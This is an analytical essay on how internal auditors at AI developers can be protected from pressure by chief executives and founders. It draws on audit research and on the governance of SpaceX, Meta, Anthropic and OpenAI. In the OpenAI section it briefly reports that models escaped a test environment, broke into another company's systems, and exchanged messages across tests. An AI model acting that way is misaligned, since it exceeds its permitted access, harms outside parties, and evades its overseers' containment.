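Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes programmes that rotate promising finance employees through the chief audit executive post for three to five years. While in the post, these employees have to audit people who may soon decide what job they get next.

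Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors to respond to management's aggressive policy on when to record revenue. They varied whether auditors could expect to move into senior management and how much control the board had over those promotions. According to Hoos and colleagues' summary, auditors were less objective when they expected to become senior managers, and also when the audit committee had more power. The second finding suggests that moving a power from the chief executive to directors does not always make auditors freer, because auditors have a reason to please a committee that controls their promotion.

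Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, studied whether auditors would report a fraud they had already found. His experiment varied whether the company was grooming its auditors for management and whether the fraud amounted to 1% or 30% of net income. Auditors who were being groomed were less likely to report the fraud to their superior, and the size of the fraud made no difference. Nearly all participants agreed that the auditor had a personal responsibility to report, so Eller concludes that career incentives explain the result better than confusion about duty. His study measured intentions in an imaginary case, and the report went to a superior instead of to the directors.

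Ege also cites work on real companies by Christ, Messier and their colleagues that links the use of internal audit as a training ground for future managers to higher accounting risk and higher external audit fees. These companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to internal audit. By contrast, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020), a survey experiment with auditors in the US and India, found that career auditors and future managers made similar judgments about fraud and control risks. The combination of career path and reporting line, whether to the audit committee's chair or the chief financial officer, had no significant effect either. There may be no effect, or the short written case used in the experiment may have been too weak to reveal one.

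A developer should probably bar its chief audit executive from taking a management job for some years after leaving the post. An engineer on loan to the audit team is a harder case, because they will normally want to return to research, where the head of research will have a say in which project they join. The cooling-off period that Gomez and colleagues recommend doesn't address this concern about the engineer's future. The audit committee could agree the terms of the engineer's return before the assignment starts.

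### Company records

Experiments show what auditors say they would do. To find out whether internal audit affects what executives do, Ege combined the IIA's confidential surveys of chief audit executives with records of misconduct by senior managers. His sample covered 1,398 firm-years (one company in one year) from 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. He counted a firm-year as having misconduct if the authorities alleged intentional wrongdoing or foreign bribery, or if the company later settled a shareholder class action about that period.

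Ege scored each internal audit function from zero to six, with one point for each of the following:

- above-median experience among its auditors
- an above-median share of auditors with professional certificates
- above-median training hours
- no use of the function as a training ground for managers
- functional reporting to the audit committee
- above-average spending for the industry, relative to sales

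Companies with better internal audit scores had less misconduct, even after controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. With other factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in internal audit quality was associated with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the probability of misconduct, from a base of 1.6%, or a reduction of nearly 30%. A second method of calculation gave a reduction of about 24%.

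The reporting line doesn't seem to have produced this result. Ege statistically grouped the six ingredients into competence, which mostly reflected experience and certificates, and objectivity, which mostly reflected the reporting line and spending. Competence was associated with less misconduct, but objectivity showed no significant relationship once he controlled for other factors. When he tested the six ingredients separately, only certification was significant. In the version later published as a journal article (Ege 2015), the main result also held after he controlled for the quality of the company's internal controls.

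Reporting lines may still matter. About 87% of the firm-years in Ege's data already had functional reporting to the committee, so he had few companies without it to compare. He also relied on chief audit executives' survey answers, and the formal answer can be misleading. He quotes an audit committee member at a Nasdaq company whose chief audit executive "technically" reported to the committee's chair but actually reported to the chief executive. Companies like that would count as independent in his data.

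Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, used the same IIA database to study earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother. They looked for unusual accruals, which are income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Ege reports that companies with better internal audit had smaller unusual accruals that lowered profits, but there was no such difference in those that raised profits. This is consistent with good auditors stopping managers from loading losses into an already bad year to make later years look better. It doesn't suggest that the auditors stopped managers from inflating profits, which probably worries most shareholders more.

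Prawitt and colleagues also compared companies that narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts with those that narrowly missed them. Those that missed had better internal audit, perhaps because their auditors had resisted a convenient last-minute adjustment. Yet the companies that narrowly met their forecasts had no worse internal audit than companies in general. The main weakness of such work is its reliance on unusual accruals, which are a poor sign of deliberate wrongdoing. Ege cites research that found little or no correlation between unusual accruals and known cases.

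Parker, Daugherty and colleagues (2015) argue in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* that independence and competence are jointly important. The idea is appealing because an auditor needs competence to understand the evidence and independence to report it without fear. Ege tested for a combined effect on misconduct and found none, but he cautioned that the auditors at all the companies in his sample may have been objective enough for competence to make the difference. Both results could be right if independence matters a lot up to some minimum and competence matters more above it.

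Studies from other countries don't settle the matter. *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, a UK study, concluded that companies should focus more on their auditors' competence. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a Malaysian study, initially found larger unusual accruals where internal audit was better, which the researchers had not expected.

### Whether good auditors cause good conduct

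All the studies of company records share a selection problem. A board that pays for skilled auditors may also take care to hire honest executives, and a chief executive with nothing to hide has less reason to resist a strong audit team. Either way, companies with good auditors would tend to have better conduct even if the auditors had no effect. Ege could control for the share of independent directors and for whether the chief executive chaired the board, but he had no measure of the chief executive's honesty.

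Ege looked at what companies did after misconduct came to light. He compared 217 firm-years from companies with misconduct against 217 from similar companies without it. The first group had less competent internal audit during the misconduct and improved it afterwards, apparently by hiring more experienced and certified people. Their auditors' objectivity scores were no different from the other group's in either period. Someone evidently believed that better auditors would help, but that doesn't show they did. The companies may also have been trying to satisfy regulators. Ege notes that when the drug company Amgen settled a case over illegal marketing, its agreement with the government required it to set up audits by competent internal auditors.

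Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In Ege's sample, the share of internal audit functions reporting to the audit committee rose from 51% in 2000 to more than 90% from 2004, while recorded misconduct declined over the decade. But Sarbanes-Oxley also changed boards, external audits and the testing of controls during those years, and investigations of the later cases may not have finished when he collected the data. A rule that changed only the reporting line would have been a better test. In 2003 the SEC asked for comments on making audit committees responsible for internal auditors' appointment and pay, but dropped the idea.

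Recorded misconduct also includes only what someone exposed. If weak auditors help executives hide wrongdoing, or strong auditors expose more of it, companies with weak auditors will look better by comparison than they should. That would make good internal audit seem less useful than it is, whereas selection would tend to make it seem more useful, and no one knows which bias is larger.

Experiments avoid selection bias because the researcher assigns each auditor's reporting line. Their results therefore deserve weight, even though participants don't risk losing their jobs.

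### How often auditors come under pressure

Auditors' fear of reprisals appears to be realistic. Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor, investigated it for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a report for the IIA's research foundation. They surveyed 494 North American chief audit executives, and also held interviews and focus groups. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main figures:

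- 54.7% had received an instruction to omit or modify an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an instruction to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

Some executives threatened to fire the auditor, and a few threats were physical. The Journal of Accountancy reports that others cut the audit team's staff or budget, which chief audit executives told the researchers they took as a hint. Budget cuts can have innocent explanations, so some audit executives may have mistaken an ordinary cut for pressure.

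Auditors reported whether such incidents had ever happened, so the survey doesn't measure how common they are in a given year. It also relied on auditors' own accounts, and a manager might describe an "instruction to modify a finding" as correcting a mistake. Auditors who had experienced such incidents may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the figures are high for a group that, if Ege's data are any guide, mostly had formal reporting lines to audit committees. Such a reporting line evidently doesn't stop executives from trying to influence findings.

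A larger survey, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure*, produced a lower figure. It had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, of whom 26% were chief audit executives and 44% ordinary staff. The magazine CFO reported that 23% had been told to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, while another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two groups together for a "pressure score" of 34%. That assumes everyone who declined to answer had received such an instruction, which is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 23%. Executives also have more reason to pressure a chief audit executive, who controls the final report, than a junior auditor, which may explain part of the gap between the surveys.

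Both surveys are about a decade old, and no comparable one seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The IIA's more recent surveys cover reporting lines, budgets and extra duties in detail, so the IIA could easily add a question about suppressed findings.

Eller describes a 2006 survey that asked 119 chief audit executives at companies subject to Sarbanes-Oxley what they would do next if they suspected fraud. Of these, 59% would investigate further, 15% would report to the chief executive or finance chief, and only 11% would go straight to the audit committee. Investigating first is sensible in most cases, because it avoids alarming directors over a mistake such as a misread invoice. But if the suspect is the chief executive, each further request for records gives them another chance to discover the investigation.

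### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies is about the use of AI models, so a board can't use them to estimate how likely its auditors are to catch a leader misusing one. The findings about auditors' fears and ambitions should carry over best, because they don't depend on what the company makes. Eller summarises an experiment by Xu and Ziegenfuss in which auditors were more willing to report fraud if whistleblowers received cash rewards or long-term employment contracts. That result supports the specimen charter's clause on vesting after a removal.

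Ege also found that, after allowing for other factors, companies whose founder was still chief executive were more likely to have misconduct. Founders run several of the leading AI developers. But they ran only about 5% of the companies in his sample, so the finding rests on few cases, and it is weak evidence about any individual founder.

Auditors at an AI developer also need to be competent, but they need some different skills. The certificates in Ege's study were for internal auditors, public accountants and fraud examiners. They may indicate care and professional pride, which would help anywhere, but earning one doesn't teach an auditor to tell from a storage log whether a transfer of weights was routine. The certificates probably mattered because they reflected skills relevant to the auditors' work, so a developer that hired only certified accountants would lack some of the skills its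 own audits require.

Auditing model use also calls for more judgment than auditing payments, because the rules are newer and normal behaviour is harder to define. *The Importance of the Chief Audit Executive's Communication* (2015) suggests that this gives the head of the team more influence. In that experiment, chief audit executives told their staff to emphasise either cutting costs or effective controls. The message swayed the auditors' judgments, especially when the task was ambiguous. If a chief executive wins over the chief audit executive, the rest of the team may go along without anyone giving an improper order.

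Clear rules matter for deterrence too. In a 1990 experiment by Schneider and Wilner, which Ege summarises, the presence of internal auditors deterred accounting irregularities only when the sums were large, the breach of accounting rules was unambiguous, and the managers had relatively little incentive to cheat. A leader who wants a private copy of a frontier model may have a very strong incentive. If the company has never written down what its leaders may do with its models, an auditor will also struggle to show that any particular use was a breach.

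Accounting misconduct differs from misuse of an AI model most in the evidence it leaves. It distorts records that external auditors, tax authorities and investors also examine, and a false entry may stay in the books for years. Ege found that companies with better internal audit also had less misconduct outside the accounts, including foreign bribery, which is the closest his data come to misuse of a model. That result was weaker, since none of the separate components of audit quality was significant. Bribery also requires a payment, while a leader who runs a model without its safeguards may leave only a log entry on a system that their own staff maintain.

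Researchers couldn't easily repeat Ege's study for AI developers either. He counted lawsuits and enforcement actions across hundreds of companies over ten years, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and there is no similar public record of executives misusing models.

*Combating corporate reporting fraud* (Tapestry Networks, 2024) describes a discussion among leading European audit committee chairs about recent frauds in which senior executives had colluded. One chair thought that internal auditors, external auditors and the board would all find a very complex fraud hard to spot "without inside intelligence". At an AI developer, that intelligence would probably come from an engineer whom the chief executive had asked to copy the weights or switch off a safeguard. The engineer would need to know that the auditors exist and trust them not to tell the chief executive about the report.

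## Where to report when the chief executive controls the board

An audit charter can stop a chief executive from dismissing the chief audit executive, but shareholders can still replace the directors who enforce it. At most listed companies no single shareholder has enough votes to do that, but Elon Musk does at SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg has long had enough at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures that prevent the chief executive from replacing at least some directors.

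A founder chief executive who can remove directors may never need to do so. Directors who know they could be removed may settle for a shorter inquiry or a milder conclusion, and an outsider reading the minutes would see nothing unusual.

### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and their holders also elect a majority of the board in a separate vote. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus said that Musk, its chief executive and chairman, would control the election of that majority through his Class B shares, and of the remaining directors through his combined votes. The prospectus left his percentage of the votes blank. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter of objection sent days before the listing, put his voting power at 85.1% before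 the offering and 88.4% after it. The second figure is doubtful because, according to a footnote in the letter, SpaceX had not disclosed post-offering votes, but his majority isn't in question.

SpaceX is a controlled company, and it said it would use the exemptions that Nasdaq allows. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or nominating and compensation committees made up entirely of independent directors. The exemptions don't cover the audit committee, so Musk can't sit on it or appoint an employee. But the people who pick candidates for the audit committee don't have to be independent of him, so he could replace a troublesome member with a friend who passes Nasdaq's independence tests.

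A chief executive who controls the board would find it hard to force out a director quietly. Under US securities rules, a listed company must promptly disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, if its executives know of the disagreement. No equivalent rule applies when a chief audit executive leaves.

The Council's most important objection for auditors is that, by its reading of the proposed charter, only the Class B holders could remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he controls the Class B votes. An audit committee with proof that he had misused a model could hire outside lawyers, go to the authorities or resign, but the board could not dismiss him.

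Shareholders would also struggle to act on an audit report that the directors had ignored. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware duty of oversight doesn't govern its directors. Under the bylaws the Council described, an investor would need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf, which would be a very expensive stake in a company this large. Most other shareholder disputes would go to a Texas business court or to arbitration, with no class actions.

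The proposed charter would also let Musk and some other directors compete with SpaceX and take certain business opportunities for themselves. This would narrow what counts as a breach, so an auditor who found Musk running a rival AI project would have to show that he had used the company's models, staff or chips for it.

The Council asked SpaceX for a single class of voting shares or, failing that, for the extra votes to expire within seven years. It also asked for an independent chair, or a lead independent director with approval over agendas and the information that reaches the board. That last request would help auditors with little downside, because a chief executive who chairs the board can otherwise keep an awkward finding off the full board's agenda even after the audit committee has discussed it.

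Meta has a simpler version of the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names Zuckerberg as a holder of super-voting shares, and these have given him a majority of the votes since Meta listed in 2012. Meta's auditors can report to independent directors, but Zuckerberg can vote any director off the board.

### Anthropic

Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Control is split between two special shares with no economic value. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), four of the seven board seats go to the trust and three to the founders.

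According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four were filled in October 2026. The trustees included the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

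Who could remove a member of Anthropic's audit committee depends on which seat that member holds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post from early October, names the directors before the company's stock market listing. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had one seat vacant. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi. Since the Amodeis are executives, any audit committee of three independent directors from that board would include at least two elected by the trust. The founders could use their Class F votes to vote to remove Razavi, but not the directors elected by the trust.

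This is much better protection than SpaceX's auditors have, but a director can still lose a committee seat without leaving the board, because boards normally choose their own committees. With one trust seat vacant, the board had three directors from each side, and loops reports that the chief executive broke ties. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei could have the deciding vote on who sits on the audit committee whenever the trust leaves a seat empty.

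Anthropic, also a controlled company, has used its exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. She would therefore help choose some of the directors who might have to judge her brother's conduct, though not those the trust elects.

The trust also has limits. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a commentary on the filing (Popular AI, 2026). They could replace directors who hid an audit report, but only if they learned that the report existed. The founders helped select the initial trustees, which the law scholar Kevin Frazier described to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts" on those people's character.

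Others can also overrule the trust or fail to enforce it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own share class, side with them. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce it.

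No single founder controls the Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A chief executive accused of misuse would therefore need the support of several colleagues. This is some protection, although co-founders who have worked together for years may well support each other.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman has no block of votes that would let him replace OpenAI's directors. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the conditions for that restructuring, gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and so must every member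 of its Audit & Risk Committee, which is the obvious place for the company's new auditors to report.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the committee's members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.

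Kolter's right to observe is the most useful part of the agreement for auditors. He can attend when the chief audit executive presents a finding about Altman to the Audit & Risk Committee, and the company can't remove him from the foundation's board.

The two boards consist mostly of the same people, which weakens this arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found in September that Kolter was the only director who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. It also noted that two new members of both boards run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum required a second foundation-only director within a year, and Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September and became a non-voting observer on the company's. The two foundation-only directors can raise concerns, but they can't outvote colleagues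 who appointed the company's board and also sit on it.

Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. This is good evidence that the committee uses its powers. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has dedicated staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. As early as May, staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages but hadn't grasped the significance. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures. Without its own auditors, a committee that can halt a release still depends on management to tell it that something has gone wrong.

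The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a smaller role. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its power to appoint directors. It must also give notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes, under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI could probably dismiss its chief audit executive without giving any of these notices.

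### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has called the ownership a temporary arrangement in which Altman had no financial interest. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a long memo for the independent directors. He built much of it from screenshots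 that another executive, Mira Murati, had given him, and conceded that some of what he believed at the time was secondhand.

OpenAI's new board commissioned a law firm to review the events. Stokel-Walker recounts that the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI didn't publish the full review, and people involved still dispute what happened.

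An internal audit function could have helped with some of this. Ownership of the startup fund was on record, and auditors routinely compare executives' declared interests with company registers and contracts. They could also have checked what directors heard about safety reviews against each model's files and told the board whether a required review had taken place. Internal audit would have helped less with ChatGPT's launch. The directors mainly needed a rule about which product decisions management had to bring to them, although an auditor could have pointed out that there wasn't one.

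The larger benefit might have been better evidence. The directors relied on a colleague's memo and another executive's screenshots, and they gave the public and the staff very little explanation. A dated report from an auditor who had inspected the original records would have been harder to attribute to a personal quarrel. It might also have led the directors to a milder remedy than dismissal, such as a formal warning or a new disclosure rule.

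Auditors could not have told the directors whether to trust Altman, because candour depends partly on what someone chooses to leave out of a conversation. They also could not have kept the staff or the investors on the board's side. The directors who received any report would have been gone within days, so a finding about a chief executive should also go to someone outside the board, or there should at least be a rule that incoming directors must receive it.

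### The case for founder control

In 2023, OpenAI's investors helped bring back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. This also supports the founders' main argument, that a developer needs protection from its investors. Shareholders who would lose money from a scandal may prefer to keep misconduct quiet, so spreading the votes more widely would not necessarily help an auditor.

A developer that delays a risky model gives up revenue, and shareholders with enough votes could replace the directors who allowed the delay. Anthropic's founders each own a modest stake, so without special votes they would have little say after the listing. Its prospectus, as quoted by KSL, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar rationale. The company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while allowing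 investors to profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

The Class F share also lets the founders give away most of their wealth without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That reduces their financial motive to rush a product. It also means they could run the company while bearing little of the financial cost of damaging it.

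Investors don't seem to have suffered from such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies listing with several share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the returns, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand them. Share prices are also weak evidence of whether executives misuse their power. The Council of Institutional Investors accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but believes that unequal voting rights damage that value in the long run.

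A founder has good reason to resist investors and needs votes on directors, mergers and strategy to protect a safety mission, but this doesn't justify the power to remove an audit committee member during an inquiry into the founder's own conduct. Founders could reply that any seat outside their control gives investors a way to gain influence, and that a hostile director could use inquiries to push for faster releases. This is a reason to give such seats to people with no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic does with its trust.

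### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to let the chief audit executive report to somebody the chief executive can't remove. At Anthropic that person could be the chair of the trust, and at OpenAI the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. SpaceX and Meta have no such person, so they would have to create such a position, perhaps an audit committee seat that only the public shareholders fill.

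Trustees and outside directors have other jobs, and they would need a budget for technical advice to understand a report about access to model weights. Reporting to them would also reveal the company's secrets to more people. If the auditor went to the trust first, the audit committee might reasonably feel that it no longer supervised its own auditor. It would be better for the auditor to go to the committee first, and to the trust only if the committee had not acted within, say, 30 days or if its members had a conflict of interest.

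A developer could also require an outsider's consent before anyone dismisses the chief audit executive. OpenAI could put this rule in its Corporate Governance Guidelines, which the company can't amend without the foundation's written approval under the California Attorney General's memorandum. The two boards overlap so much that this would offer less protection than it seems to, so the rule should require consent from Kolter's committee or the foundation-only directors. However, someone who rarely sees the auditor's work could keep a poor one in post. Requiring only notice and written reasons would avoid this problem, but a determined chief executive could get around that requirement more easily.

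Copying audit reports to a regulator would help when every director is loyal to the founder. OpenAI already has a channel for this. Its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year, with timely information about operations. At those meetings, the office could ask for audit findings about leaders. It can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the major transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it might lack the skills to interpret a disputed access log.

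Routinely copying internal audit reports to a regulator would probably make the reports worse. If auditors soften their findings for fear that an audit committee will overreact, they would probably soften them more for a government office. Managers would also speak less freely, and the company's lawyers would worry about giving plaintiffs evidence. A government might use what it learned about a model's weaknesses for its own purposes. A narrower duty would avoid much of this by requiring the company to send the regulator only substantiated findings of executive misuse that the board had left unresolved, and a notice whenever a chief audit executive departed.

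Fixed terms would also protect auditors and directors. A chief audit executive with a single five-year term, removable only for serious misconduct or incapacity, would not have to worry about renewal. But the company would have to keep a mediocre auditor for longer, and in the final year the auditor might seek a job from the executives under audit, unless the contract ruled that out.

The usual way to protect directors from removal is a staggered board, in which only some seats come up for election each year. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove these directors only for cause, so a founder would have to wait years to replace a whole audit committee. Many investors dislike staggered boards because they protect bad directors as well as good ones. Anthropic plans to adopt one, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms, but only after the founders' Class F share is gone.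 Its directors would therefore get this protection only after the founders had lost the votes to remove them.

A founder who already controls the votes can refuse all of these remedies, or accept them and later remove them. Investors and regulators have the most influence before a listing, when the company still needs their money or approval. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. Investors could ask at the same time for the chief audit executive to have a guaranteed reporting line to that committee.

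## Bringing leaders' own use of AI into the audit plan

Auditors with a secure line to independent directors can still miss executive misuse of AI if the audit plan doesn't cover it. No team can examine everything at an AI developer in one year, and leaders' own use of models is easy to leave out, even when no one means to hide it.

### How auditors choose what to examine

The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a 2025 guide, describes the usual steps:

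1. The chief audit executive studies the company's strategy, organisation chart and minutes, and talks to directors and managers.
2. The auditors list everything they could audit, which the profession calls the audit universe. Entries can be departments, processes, computer systems, projects or suppliers.
3. They rate the risks, usually by likelihood and impact. They estimate each risk as if management had done nothing about it (inherent risk), and again with the existing controls in place (residual risk).
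4. They set priorities. In the guide's example, auditors examine high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months, moderate ones every 19 to 24 months, and low ones every 25 to 36 months or never.
5. The chief audit executive estimates the staff time, drafts the plan, takes comments from directors and senior managers, and asks the board to approve it.

The IIA's Standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year. When drawing up the audit plan, internal auditors must also consider IT governance, fraud, and the company's compliance and ethics programmes. A leader's misuse of a model could come under any of these, so the auditors working on each one could assume that another audit will cover it.

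### How leaders drop out

Auditors can miss leaders' own use of AI when they draw up the list of areas to audit. The IIA suggests dividing up the company the way management does, because this makes it easier to coordinate with other teams. At an AI developer, the list might then include "storage of model weights", with the security engineers as the people to examine. The chief executive can give those engineers orders but doesn't belong to any one department, and so might not appear on the list. Some companies check the list against their staff records for omissions, and an auditor who did this from the top of the organisation chart down would notice that the chief executive was missing.

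Ratings are a bigger problem. Auditors work out residual risk with managers' help, since managers know the controls best. Many companies also have a risk register, a list of risks scored by the risk management team. Under the guide, auditors should rely on it only after checking it and concluding that the company manages risk effectively. But an otherwise careful register can still omit the chief executive, because few employees would volunteer to list their boss as a risk and score it.

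Auditors may also skip an area because another team covers it. For example, they may see no need to audit transfers of model weights if the security team already monitors every one. Relying on that team is reasonable when the threat is a foreign hacker, but less so when the threat is the leaders themselves, because the security team works for them.

Finally, senior managers can ask internal auditors for advice, and many chief audit executives reserve time for such requests. An executive who wants to avoid scrutiny could keep the auditors busy with useful projects instead of obstructing them. The Standards offer some protection. According to PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit*, they require auditors to tell the board about conflicting demands on their time and about any high-risk area that the plan leaves out. The second requirement helps only if somebody has rated the area as high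 risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's auditors score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They audit a risk every year if it scores 15 or more, every two years if it scores 8 to 14, and every three years or not at all if it scores lower. The scores below are invented.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Audit frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the model weights | 3 | 5 | 15 | Every year |
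| A leader takes a private copy of the weights | 3 | 5 | 15 | Every year |
| Customers receive wrong bills | 4 | 2 | 8 | Every two years |
| The company pays a supplier twice | 3 | 2 | 6 | Every three years or never |

The head of security reads the draft and objects to the second row. Two people must approve any export of weights, and no leader has ever asked for one. The head of security proposes a likelihood of 1, and the auditors accept it.

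| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Audit frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the model weights | 3 | 5 | 15 | Every year |
| A leader takes a private copy of the weights | **1** | 5 | **5** | **Every three years or never** |
| Customers receive wrong bills | 4 | 2 | 8 | Every two years |
| The company pays a supplier twice | 3 | 2 | 6 | Every three years or never |

The risk of a leader having a private copy of the weights now ranks below the risk of paying a supplier twice. Since it no longer counts as high, the auditors don't have to tell the board that they have left it out of the plan. The argument for the lower rating is also circular, because it assumes that the two-person rule works, and the cancelled audit would have tested whether the rule holds when the chief executive makes the request.

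The head of security may be sincere, and even right, since recorded misconduct by senior managers was rare in Ege's data. But multiplying likelihood by impact can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. A board could ask to see the auditors' rating next to management's, with the reason for any change, or have the auditors schedule this risk by its inherent score. It would be simpler to set a minimum audit frequency that applies whatever the rating. The law already requires auditors in heavily regulated industries to do some audits on a fixed cycle, even where the risk is low.

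### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) is the best-known argument for internal audit at AI developers, but it contains little about this risk. It starts by arguing that these companies are hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, released models are hard to keep from doing harm, and models spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. It adds that the risks are difficult to estimate and that developers had mostly not adopted the risk management that is normal in other industries.

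He thinks internal auditors could help by finding practices that don't work. For example, the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities are often the people who built it and want to release it. Developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, which gives staff a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company takes its promises seriously.

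The chief audit executive could also tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are. And auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who thinks a model is showing signs of seeking power and whose research lead threatens to fire them for saying so.

Schuett concedes three limits. Audits cause friction and delay. He supposes that auditors would have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, which might have held up the release for weeks or months, though he thinks such a delay could have been in the company's interest too. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors, so he wants outside assessors as well. The benefits also depend on the individuals, and few people know both auditing and AI. He doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, but he expects that regulation will eventually be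 necessary because developers shouldn't mark their own homework. (His remark that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function is now out of date.)

He says executives may mislead the board or pressure the auditors, but the people he describes misusing models are terrorists, cybercriminals and other malicious actors. He suggests that auditors hire outside specialists to attack the company's defences, but he doesn't suggest that the specialists pose as the chief executive.

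Gomez and colleagues are more specific about what to audit, and divide the work into three levels:

- Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.
- System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs, usage monitoring and protection of the weights. Auditors can borrow most of the methods from ordinary IT auditing.
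- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, who can override them, and what reaches the board. They are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and procedures and still failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

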